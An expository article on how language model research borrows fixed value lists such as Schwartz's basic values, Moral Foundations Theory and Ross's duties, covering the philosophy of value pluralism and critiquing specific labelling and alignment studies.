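# Fixed lists of values as stand-ins for value pluralism in language model research

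## Value pluralism and the idea of a fixed list

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and then produces new text. People ask language models for advice on practical and moral matters, and the answers tend to favour some considerations over others, such as candour over tact or safety over freedom. Researchers describe this tendency as the model expressing values. To measure or change those values, researchers need names for them, which they often take from a list made for a different purpose.

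Three lists recur in this research. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) sorts values into ten broad types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) divides duties into fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for past wrongs), gratitude, justice, beneficence (improving the condition of others), self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others).

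A fixed list is a closed set of categories that a researcher adopts before examining any model answer. The alternative is an open vocabulary, in which the labeller writes whatever value names seem to suit the situation. Fixed lists let a researcher compare two models, or a model and a human population, directly, because both receive scores under the same headings. Doubts about fixed lists come mostly from philosophers who think that there are many values and that they behave in ways a row of scores cannot show.

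### From a list to a score

In a list-based method, the researcher chooses the categories, assigns each questionnaire item or answer to a category, and then combines the labels. The result is either a profile, with one number per category, or a decision for or against some act.

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) used surveys to build value profiles of people from the ten types. Respondents rated 56 or 57 single values, such as "honest" or "wealth", as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Earlier analyses had tied 45 of these values to the ten types, and each type's score was the average rating of its values. Across samples from 13 nations, benevolence scored highest and power lowest. A language model's ratings can be scored in the same way, but whether the scores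 then mean the same thing is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Many studies of models label free-text answers instead of ratings, which makes the second step harder. Schwartz warns survey researchers against inferring a person's basic values from single opinions, because several values may lie behind one opinion. Someone who names free speech as the most important goal for society probably values tolerance, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. A model's answer to a moral question is more like an opinion than a rating of importance, so the warning applies to models too.

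For the route from labels to a decision, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, provide an unusually explicit example. They trained a model named Kaleido to score each value, right or duty that might bear on an action in two respects. Relevance is whether the value bears on the action, and how much. Valence is whether it speaks for or against the action. The overall verdict on an action *a* is then a sum over all the values, rights and duties *v* that Kaleido has generated for it:

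V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here R(v|a) stands for relevance and V(v|a) for valence. In an invented example, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and counts against a certain lie (−1), while a friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and counts for it (+1). The sum is −0.1, which is slightly against the lie. Sorensen and colleagues point out that users can inspect each contribution and give a weight of zero to any value they want to leave out.

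Kaleido uses an open vocabulary, and its training data contain about 4,200 different value labels, compared with Schwartz's ten. It differs from a fixed-list method only in the first step, since the same formula would work just as well on ten categories. But if two opposed considerations receive the same label in that step, and the researcher keeps only the label, no formula applied afterwards can distinguish them.

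### Pluralism, monism and their neighbours

People talk about many values, such as happiness, liberty and friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) frames the question as whether these all reduce to one "supervalue". Value monism is the view that they do. For example, a utilitarian who thinks only pleasure is good in itself is a monist, and thinks friendship and knowledge matter because of the pleasure they bring. Value pluralism is the view that there are several values that don't reduce to one another or to a supervalue.

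Pluralism in this sense does not imply relativism, the view that all value systems are equally true. A pluralist can consistently hold that cruelty is bad everywhere. Political pluralism is a separate view about the restrictions that governments may place on people's freedom to live by their own values. Some of its defenders argue from the plurality of moral values, but one can defend toleration on other grounds. A developer can therefore want a model to serve people of many faiths and parties without taking a view on whether values reduce to one.

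The distinction between foundational and non-foundational pluralism matters more for lists. Foundational pluralists believe that there is more than one value at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralists accept that there are many values in everyday choices but explain them by a single underlying value. On this view, painting produces beauty and reading produces knowledge, and both beauty and knowledge then produce amounts of the same value. The philosopher G. E. Moore held a version of this view. He thought that many different things are good because they all have one property, goodness, in varying degrees.

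A monist can therefore use a list of ten values without contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a monist may even recommend that people think in plural terms, if aiming directly at the one fundamental value tends to go badly. The number of names on a list also doesn't settle how many values there are, since a single word such as "well-being" may cover pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Adding up the entries fits Moore's picture, because each entry then stands for an amount of the same thing, although Moore himself thought that the value of a combination need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A foundational pluralist who adds them up has to explain what the units are. Philosophers call the absence of a common scale incommensurability, and they disagree about whether pluralism implies it.

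One argument for value pluralism, from Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, starts from regret. A person who rightly tells a friend a painful truth may still reasonably regret the hurt. If there were only one value, the better option would contain more of it, and it is hard to see what there would be to regret. Thomas Hurka replies that monists can account for regret, because giving one person ten units of pleasure instead of giving another person five leaves the second with nothing, which is a real loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this explains regret but questions whether it explains moral regret, since for the monist only the total matters morally. Monists also claim that their view explains more, because it says what makes the things on a list values, which a bare list does not. Patricia Marino objects that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if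 values are plural. The dispute is unresolved, and anyone who adopts a list faces the same demand to say what makes its items values.

Psychologists use "pluralism" and "monism" in a different sense. Graham and colleagues call themselves pluralists because they think explaining how people make moral judgments requires more than one basic element. They oppose monи́sts such as Lawrence Kohlberg, who traced moral development to justice alone. Since this dispute is about human psychology, a utilitarian could accept everything these psychologists have found about the five foundations and still maintain that happiness is the only thing of value.

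### Descriptive and normative lists

The three lists differ in the same way as the two disputes. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about which goals are desirable, and a person's score records how important each goal is to that person. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". Both lists classify what people care about, and neither includes a claim that people are right to care about it.

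Ross presents his list of duties as true, and not only as a report of what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) classes his theory as pluralistic and deontological, meaning that it recognises several basic duties and rivals both Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. Its central notion is the prima facie duty, a consideration that makes an act one's duty unless a weightier one opposes it. On Ross's view, a person's having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it, whether or not the person cares. He starts from the main moral convictions of "the plain man", which he regards as knowledge, so his list is not wholly separate from a list of what people believe.

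A descriptive score cannot by itself guide conduct, as an example from survey research shows. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who agreed tended to score higher on universalism and hedonism, while those who disagreed tended to score higher on conformity and tradition. These correlations help predict who will hold which opinion, but they cannot be used to determine which opinion is correct.

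The same holds for a language model. Suppose a model's profile matches the cross-national average, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. This tells us how the model answers, but concluding that it ought to answer this way requires a further premise, such as that a widely used system should reflect what most people think important. That premise may be a good one, but it is an ethical or political claim that someone has to argue for. The gap is easy to overlook when a researcher uses a survey profile as a training target, because the researcher is then treating a description of a population as a standard for the model.

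Conflict between values is also distinct from disagreement between people. Schwartz observes that each person holds numerous values, with varying degrees of importance, so one person can be torn between honesty and kindness. Two people who rank the same values differently can disagree without either feeling torn. A model that reproduced the full spread of human opinion would address only disagreement between people, whereas value pluralism concerns the conflict within one person.

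### A lie to protect a friend's feelings

Sorensen and colleagues illustrate their labels with the situation "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", which also shows how much the choice of list matters. Honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant. With an open vocabulary, the conflict is easy to see because each side has its own name.

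Schwartz's table of items places "honest" under benevolence, one of his ten types, together with "helpful", "forgiving", "loyal" and "responsible". The goal of benevolence is the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact, which surely includes a friend's feelings. So the main reason for the lie and the main reason against it fall into the same category. Conformity, which covers politeness and the restraint of actions likely to upset others, gives some further reason to lie. A labeller who recorded only the category could credit a model with benevolence whether it lied or told the truth.

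Of the five moral foundations, care supports the lie. It is less clear which foundation opposes it, because honesty is not one of them. A labeller might file deception under fairness, whose opposite is cheating, or under loyalty, whose opposite is betrayal. But loyalty to a friend could also be a reason to spare her feelings. The published names don't determine which foundation applies, so two research teams could write different labelling instructions in good faith.

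Ross puts the duty not to lie under fidelity, because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes to tell the truth. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, a later philosophical paper on his theory, notes that elsewhere in his book he also treats lying as a breach of non-maleficence, since a lie normally injures the person who hears it. Beneficence counts in favor of the lie because it spares the friend pain, and non-maleficence arguably does too, if a hurtful truth counts as an injury. Ross thinks it is sometimes right to lie. In such a case the duty of fidelity still applies, but a weightier duty overrides it.

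Anyone who relies on a list of this kind has four questions to answer about it.

- Is it complete? Ross offered his division "without claiming completeness or finality", and Schwartz concedes that no test of comprehensiveness can be definitive, although researchers in 18 countries added values they thought missing and found no eleventh type. Graham and colleagues expected their own list to change within several years.
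- Are its categories distinct? Honesty and kindness share a heading in Schwartz's scheme. Ross, according to *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, ended by folding both justice and self-improvement into beneficence.
- Does it register context? The lie looks different if the friend has asked for a frank opinion the day before a job interview, and a label that reads "honesty" in both cases does not show the difference.
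- How do its entries combine? Schwartz and Bardi take averages, and Sorensen and colleagues compute a weighted sum. Ross denied that any principle leads from the several duties to a verdict on a particular act, and compared the verdict to a judgment about the beauty of a poem.

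## Schwartz's basic values as a measuring scheme

Schwartz's list appeals to language model researchers largely because it comes with questionnaires, scoring rules and a theory of how its ten values relate to one another. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, first set out the theory in 1992. In *Understanding values* (2022), he describes values as goals that motivate action and apply across situations. A person who values security values it at work, at home and when voting, and differs from other people mainly in how highly security ranks among their goals. A value score is therefore supposed to describe the person rather than the occasion on which they answered.

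### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, traces the ten values to three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive and well. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in every culture to recognise the values that come from them. The ten values fall into four higher-order groups, and a 2012 version of the theory subdivides six of the ten.

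| Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often meets | Self-transcendence | Dependability, caring |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation | Interpersonal, rules |
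| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation | (not split) |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Societal, personal |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Resources, dominance |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence | Self-enhancement | (not split) |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | On the border of self-enhancement and openness to change | (not split) |
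| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | (not split) |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought, action |

The newer version also adds humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image, for a total of 19 values. Schwartz and his co-workers tested it in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) on 6,059 people from ten countries and found that the answers separated into these 19.

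The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so self-direction, in the last row, is next to universalism, in the first. Tradition and conformity share one slice. The closer two values are on the circle, the more easily a single action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, such as power and universalism, or tradition and hedonism. People pursue conflicting values, but Schwartz thinks they do so on separate occasions and through separate acts.

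The circle gives researchers a prediction to test. If religious people score especially high on tradition, the correlation between religiosity and the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle and be lowest at hedonism. Schwartz reports that correlations with attitudes, behaviours and personality traits usually follow this pattern. The theory therefore does more than list ten values, because it also predicts how their scores will vary together.

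### Questionnaires and centred scores

Before researchers had a theory of basic values, they mostly measured values by collecting opinions about religion, politics or work, one domain at a time. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) cites the piecemeal results of this method as a reason for adopting Schwartz's approach.

Schwartz has written four questionnaires. In the oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey, people pick out the most and least important values on a list, then rate each value as a guiding principle. In the three Portrait Values Questionnaires, each item describes a person ("It is important to her to have a good time"), and respondents rate how similar they are to that person. The three versions have 21, 40 and 57 items, and only the longest measures all 19 values.

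These instruments differ in how well they separate the ten values. Schwartz used a statistical technique that places items close together on a map when people rate them similarly, and checked whether the items formed ten distinct regions in each sample. They did in 30% of samples with the oldest survey and 80% with the newest. Most of the failures were mild. With the oldest survey, 76% of samples either separated all ten values or separated at least eight and merged only a pair of neighbours. The comparison between instruments isn't entirely fair, because the values separate better in large samples from richer countries, and most samples for the 21-item version, which reached 79%, were of that kind.

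Some people also rate nearly everything as important, while others rarely give high ratings. Researchers usually correct for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting the average of all a person's ratings from their score on each value.

Suppose a questionnaire covers only three values, with one item each. Anna rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, so her average is 5. Boris rates them 3, 2 and 1, so his average is 2. After centring, both have +1 for benevolence, 0 for security and −1 for power, although Anna rated power higher than Boris rated benevolence.

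Now suppose Anna comes to care more about power and rates it 7. Her average rises to 6, and her centred scores become 0 for benevolence, −1 for security and +1 for power. Her centred scores for benevolence and security have each dropped by a point, although her ratings of both are unchanged. A centred score therefore measures how important a value is to a person compared with that person's other values. We can't use it to judge whether Anna cares about benevolence more than Boris does, and a negative score does not mean that she opposes the value.

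Schwartz has a good reason to prefer relative scores. Most actions promote some values at the expense of others, so a person's priorities predict behaviour better than how high their ratings are overall. But relative scores are awkward as a target for a language model, because all ten centred scores can't rise at once. A model that rates every value 6 out of 7 gets zero for everything, just like a model that rates every value 1.

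### Labelling a model's answers

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the ten values to free-text answers. Developers then usually described their goals as making models helpful, honest and harmless, or as avoiding particular risks such as insults and breaches of privacy. Yao and colleagues thought Schwartz's values would improve on this in clarity, adaptability and transparency. Because the theory defines its values and the relations between them, developers would know more precisely what they were aiming at. The same ten values could describe a new kind of risk, or another country's priorities, without a new list. People could also see from the scores which values lay behind an answer.

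They took 2,500 questions from BeaverTails, a dataset for research on safety. Most were adversarial, meaning that testers had written them to provoke harmful answers. Each question came with two answers from open-source models, which made 5,000 answers in all. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then compared each answer with 58 specific items, such as being honest or having wealth. The label was −1 if the answer opposed the item, 0 if it had no obvious connection with it, and +1 if it clearly aligned with it. (The prompts in the paper's appendix differ slightly: they list 54 items and divide the positive label into three strengths.)

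Because GPT-4's labels vary with the wording of the request, Yao and colleagues used five prompts for every answer:

- one asked for all the relevant items at once;
- one divided the items into two sets;
- one went through the items singly;
- one told GPT-4 to act as an expert in psychology and sociology;
- one changed the order of the items.

A majority vote decided each label. Where the five sets of labels were too inconsistent, three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the result. Yao and colleagues then converted the item labels into one label per basic value, so each answer became a value vector of ten numbers, each −1, 0 or +1.

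One question in the dataset is how much hitmen cost. An answer warning that hiring one is illegal and offering help receives +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer listing typical prices receives −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement, apparently because it does what the user asked. The labels make it easy to see how the two answers differ, which supports the claim about transparency.

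However, the labels do not always match Schwartz's definitions. He defines achievement as personal success, and a price list for hitmen is poor evidence that a model seeks it. In a worked example from the labelling prompt, a parent asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone, and the model explains how. The example marks the answer as opposed to independence, freedom of action and privacy, because tracking limits the daughter's freedom. This confuses the effect on another person with what the speaker wants, since self-direction in Schwartz's scheme is the goal of being independent oneself. Caring about someone else's independence is a different motive, and probably belongs under universalism or benevolence.

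Converting items to basic values also loses information. Helpfulness and honesty both fall under benevolence. An answer that is helpful but dishonest gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for honesty, and Yao and colleagues do not give a rule for combining the two into a single number.

To check the labels, the three human annotators and GPT-4 each labelled 200 answers from scratch. GPT-4's agreement with itself across different prompts was about 0.65 for the specific items and 0.72 for the ten values, at least as high as the agreement among the humans. The humans agreed with one another much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are valid, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because people often keep a label that is suggested to them.

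They also trained smaller models to predict the vectors. The best one, built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was right 83.2% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 63.0% for benevolence to 96.3% for tradition. Values that rarely come up are easy to score well on, because a predictor can answer 0 nearly every time. On 500 adversarial questions, the predicted values broadly agreed with two existing measures of safety and quality in comparing five models, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead and Vicuna-13B last. This suggests that the vectors carry information about safety, but it doesn't show that they capture values unrelated to safety, which adversarial questions seldom bring out.

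### From a label to a target

Yao and colleagues also proposed aligning models by reducing the distance between an answer's value vector and a target vector. Suppose the target is +1 for conformity, security, benevolence and achievement, and 0 for the other six values. The cautious answer about hitmen matches it except on achievement, so its Euclidean distance from the target is 1. The answer with the prices is off by 2 on both conformity and security and by 1 on benevolence, so its distance is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Training would therefore favour the cautious answer.

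The target could come from experts, a national survey or a questionnaire that a user fills in. The 2023 paper describes these options but reports no experiment in training a model toward such a target. Other researchers have since built working versions.

Targets taken from surveys have a problem that targets set by experts need not have. A survey score measures how important a value is to a person in general, whereas a FULCRA score measures whether a single answer promotes or opposes that value, and rescaling the scores to the same range does not remove this difference. Suppose a woman chooses security over stimulation in half her decisions and stimulation over security in the other half. Her decisions are scored (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which average to (0, 0). A model that gets as close as possible to (0, 0) in every answer will match her average but never decide as she does. This situation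 will be common if Schwartz is right that people pursue conflicting values through separate acts. A developer could instead compare the target with the average of many answers, but would then need another way to decide which value should take priority on each occasion.

### Survey answers from 106 models

More recently, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored 106 models (23 closed and 83 open-source) on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions on religion, politics, the economy and social life. The survey's seventh wave has about 95,000 usable respondents. Each question appeared in 625 background situations, which combined four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social rank) at five levels each, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. Schwartz's own questionnaires mention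 no context because they are meant to measure priorities that hold across situations. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure how much a model's answers vary across situations, so they treated each model as a distribution of value vectors.

The World Values Survey does not ask about Schwartz's ten values directly, so they needed a way to convert its answers. For each model they calculated

v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a|q) φ(a)

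Here P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, and φ(a) turns the answer into scores. The vector w_q contains one weight for each of the ten values. A weight is +1 if the question counts toward the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is unrelated. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each score by its own weight. For example, one question is about how important friends are. "Very important" scores 1 and "rather important" scores 0.66. A model that gives these answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.66, or about 0.9, which the formula adds to every value with a weight of +1.

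The results depend on the weights, and Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of five language models to match questions to values. For the question about friends, all five models chose stimulation and conformity. The vote did not select benevolence, which is a much more obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues cite this question as an example of high confidence because the vote was unanimous, but five models can make the same mistake. All five also come from model families that the study measures.

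With these scores, the human respondents fell into five clusters, and the models gathered in a small region at the edge of the human range. Zhang and colleagues compared groups using the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both averages and spreads. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from even the most similar country. About 92% of the gap came from a difference in averages. Nine of the 12 closed models in the main results were closest to the smallest human cluster, which contains 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Smaller open-source models were more scattered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do have values, but that these form a narrow and idealised core that doesn't reflect human diversity.

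The evidence that models differ from the average person is stronger than the evidence that they lack diversity. About half of the representative models varied less than the least varied national population. But each model's variation comes from asking it the same questions in many situations, while a country's comes from asking many people. A single person who answered the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a nation does. Zhang and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a model is trained on the writing of a whole population and so should be treated as a population, which is debatable. The finding is more relevant to social scientists who use one model in place of many respondents than to the question of whether a model's values are unusually rigid.

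Their formulas also leave out centring. One of the five human clusters, with 24.4% of respondents, has low scores on all ten values, and Zhang and colleagues call its members quiet conformists. Avoiding the top of a rating scale would produce the same pattern, and centring would remove most of it. Part of a model's distance from the human average may likewise reflect a tendency to choose emphatic answers. The descriptions of the clusters are also sometimes inconsistent. The text describes the largest cluster as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table of results gives its top three values as power, universalism and conformity.

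Some findings about change within a model are less exposed to these problems because they compare a model with itself, though they still depend on the weights. Background situations changed the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism the most and left those for universalism and benevolence almost unchanged. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also shifted their scores, with the largest increases for hedonism (0.056) and achievement (0.047).

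Zhang and colleagues used these differences to design an alignment method that uses the least resource-intensive change that works. For each value, the developer first tries a prompt, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and finally more pre-training, the resource-intensive stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A change is sufficient if it moves the score by about as much as typical countries differ from each other. They made a recommendation for each of the ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked the 20 recommendations on a second dataset.

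The recommended step matched the cheapest effective one in 14 of the 20 cases, or 70%. All 12 recommendations to use a prompt were correct, but only one of the five recommendations to fine-tune was, and neither of the two for reasoning. According to the same table, a prompt was enough in 17 cases, so always recommending a prompt, without the diagnosis, would have been right 85% of the time. In another test, a prompt raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, although the method had recommended fine-tuning for that value. The results support trying a prompt first, but give little reason to trust the method's advice about when a prompt will fail.

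### Whether models can recognise the ten values

Both projects relied on language models to decide which of Schwartz's values a text or question involves. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested that ability separately in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*. They assembled 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked models to rank the three values each text expressed most clearly. One text says that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own, and its correct label is self-direction.

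The correct labels came from two other language models. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the texts on which these models agreed, about a third of those that both had labelled. Two people then labelled each remaining text independently. At least one of them matched the models' label on 95% of the texts, but both did on only 61.1%. The two people agreed with each other on 62.4%. Because the selection favoured clear examples, people would presumably agree less often on ordinary text.

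Across 20 models, the first choice was correct for 68.3% of the texts, and the correct value was among the top three for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right. Individual human judgments matched the correct labels less often (78.1%), which is a reason to treat the models' accuracy partly as agreement with other language models.

Wrong answers tended to be close to the correct value on Schwartz's circle. Of the 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were neighbours of the correct value, compared with 24.4% expected by chance. Chetvergov and colleagues estimated the chance rate by shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors, keeping the number of times it used each label. Models chose the opposite value less often than chance would predict (6.4% against 10.8%). When a model wrongly chose a neighbour, the correct value was usually its second or third choice.

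But many confusions ran in one direction. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They often read a demand for equal treatment of everyone as kindness to particular people. They also mislabelled conformity as security, and tradition as conformity, far more often than the reverse. Only stimulation and hedonism were confused about equally in both directions. The models differed a good deal, and one labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

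These errors do not cancel out when a researcher adds up many labels. More than half of the errors crossed from one of the four higher-order groups into another, and the combined results overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Such bias could change a value profile even if the underlying texts had not changed. The size of the problem in other settings is uncertain, since the test used one language and one prompt, and the models received only the names of the values, while the human annotators also had definitions and examples.

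### Separate axes or a continuum

Yao and colleagues gave each of the ten values its own axis because the values are "motivationally distinct". Schwartz supports this choice, using the same phrase in his own account of the theory. But he also holds that the values blend into one another around the circle, as universalism does with benevolence, and that researchers may divide the circle "arbitrarily" into as many or as few categories as they find useful.

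Treating the ten values as separate axes rather than as points on a circle changes how far an answer is from a target. Suppose the target is +1 for universalism and 0 for everything else. On ten separate axes, an answer that scores +1 for benevolence alone and an answer that scores +1 for power alone are both √2, or about 1.41, from the target. But according to Schwartz's theory, the benevolence answer is close to the target, and the power answer is about as far from it as possible. If the ten values were evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, benevolence would be 0.62 from universalism, and power would be 2 from it.

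Which of two models is closer to a target can also depend on how finely the values are divided, which Schwartz himself regards as a matter of convenience. Suppose model A differs from the target by 1 on universalism, and model B differs by 1 on stimulation and by 1 on hedonism. With ten values, A is closer to the target, with a distance of 1 compared with 1.41 for B. The 19-value version splits universalism into three values but doesn't divide stimulation or hedonism. If A is off by 1 on all three parts of universalism, its distance becomes √3, or about 1.73, and B is closer.

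Surveys of people mostly support the continuum, since neighbouring values often merge in them. The errors in the Russian texts also fit it, although closeness alone can't explain why models label universalism as benevolence much more often than the reverse. Models may choose "benevolence" more often because the word is broad and familiar.

It is less clear whether the values that models express form a circle. When Zhang and colleagues used a prompt to raise or lower one value, the others changed little, and they count this precision as a success. Under Schwartz's theory, a person who comes to give power a much higher priority should give universalism a lower one. Perhaps the models had only learned to answer one group of questions differently, or perhaps their values are organised in some other way. Either possibility would weaken the case for interpreting a model's ten scores as we would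 a person's. A direct test would check whether the ten scores correlate with each other across many answers in the order that the circle predicts. Yao and colleagues report how the values correlate with types of safety risk, but not with one another.

Separate axes do have an advantage for describing a single answer, because they show when it expresses conflicting values. An answer that gives weight to both power and universalism has a positive score on each axis. On the circle, these two opposite values would cancel, and the answer would sit in the centre with answers that express no value at all. A researcher can therefore keep ten separate labels to record what an answer contains, and still use a measure of distance that treats neighbouring values as similar.

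## Moral foundations as a test for language models

Moral foundations theory concerns only how people judge right and wrong, whereas Schwartz's list also includes goals that have little to do with morality, such as pleasure and excitement. Researchers use the theory to study which kinds of wrongdoing a language model treats as serious, and which groups of people give answers similar to the model's.

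### Five foundations and their supposed origin

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the five foundations in 2004. They reviewed theories of how morality varies across cultures, including Schwartz's early work, along with lists of human universals and research on other primates. They looked for concerns that appeared in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared the foundations to taste receptors, because people everywhere have the same few kinds but cuisines differ enormously.

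Graham and colleagues match each foundation with a problem that human ancestors faced for millions of years.

| Foundation | Recurring problem | Original triggers | Present-day triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Distress in one's own child | Baby seals, cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
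| Loyalty | Forming coalitions | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Forming relationships within hierarchies | Signs of rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Sanctity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behaviour seen as deviant |

The table lists deception among the original triggers of fairness, which is some reason to classify a lie under that foundation. But the table concerns cheating by a partner in an exchange, and a lie to spare a friend's feelings is little like that kind of cheating.

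Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean organised in advance of experience, and they compare the infant mind to the first draft of a book. In one experiment they cite, young rhesus monkeys watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake or to plastic flowers. They learned to fear the snake after a single viewing, but not the flowers. On this view, children learn some moral concerns more easily than others, and their culture then develops or neglects those concerns. A girl who regularly bows to her elders in a traditional Hindu household acquires habits of respect that a girl in a secular American household may never form.

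The theory comes with five criteria for adding a foundation to the list:

- people appeal to it when judging the conduct of third parties;
- it produces quick, automatic feelings of approval or disapproval;
- it is widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal;
- there is evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it;
- a sound evolutionary model already explains it.

Haidt has since suggested liberty as a sixth foundation. Graham and colleagues think there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or only five, "but certainly more than one". They name four claims as essential to the theory: the innate first draft, its revision by culture, the priority of intuition over reasoning, and pluralism. No particular list of foundations is among them. A researcher who fixes the list at five for a study of language models therefore treats the number as settled, when Graham and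 colleagues leave it open.

Graham and colleagues base their psychological pluralism on evolution, which tends to produce a separate solution for each recurring problem. They also defend it as useful for answering old questions and raising new ones, which they call "pragmatic validity". For example, a scale that measured only justice could not have shown their finding that American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

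Usefulness is a good reason to have several categories, but a weaker reason to have these five, since a different list might be just as useful. The evolutionary argument doesn't apply to language models, which have no children to protect and no diseases to avoid. Their answers may fall into the same groups because human writing does, but researchers have to show this separately.

### Questionnaires, vignettes and word lists

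The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items in two parts. In the first, people rate how relevant various concerns are to their judgments of right and wrong. One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others." Relevance here means relevance to a person's moral judgments in general, not to a single situation as in Sorensen and colleagues' work. In the second part, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" (sanctity, also called purity). Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six items.

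Someone who rates the three purity concerns 5, 4 and 4 for relevance but rates their agreement with the three purity statements 2, 1 and 2 has an average score of 3, the same as someone who answers 3 throughout. The score does not show the gap between what a person calls important and what they condemn. Researchers have looked for a similar gap in language models.

In a second instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, people rate how wrong the behaviour in short scenes is, rather than answering questions about principles. Clifford and colleagues wrote the scenes in 2015. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness), and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). For comparison, the behaviour in some scenes, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, breaks only a social convention.

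The Moral Foundations Dictionary measures moral language in text using a list of words for each foundation. It doesn't require a questionnaire, so researchers can apply it to anything a model writes, including answers to moral dilemmas. But word counts ignore context, so "loyalty doesn't matter here" and "loyalty matters here" have the same count for loyalty.

A more basic problem with the original questionnaire is that people's answers don't fit its five foundations well. If the foundations are distinct, answers to the six care items should vary together, and likewise for the other four sets. Statistical models with five such groups fit the answers better than models with one or two, but *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fit fell well short of conventional standards in study after study. In most populations that are less WEIRD (Western, educated,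 industrialised, rich and democratic), answers to the care items varied together especially weakly, as did answers to the fairness items. Across 27 countries, answers to a shorter version of the questionnaire followed such different patterns that comparing the countries' averages may not be meaningful.

Critics can take this as evidence that the five foundations are not universal. Atari and colleagues replied by revising both the questionnaire and the list. They split fairness into equality, the wish for everyone to get the same, and proportionality, the wish for people to get what they have earned. Their new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. One equality statement is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and one proportionality statement is "I think people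 should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute".

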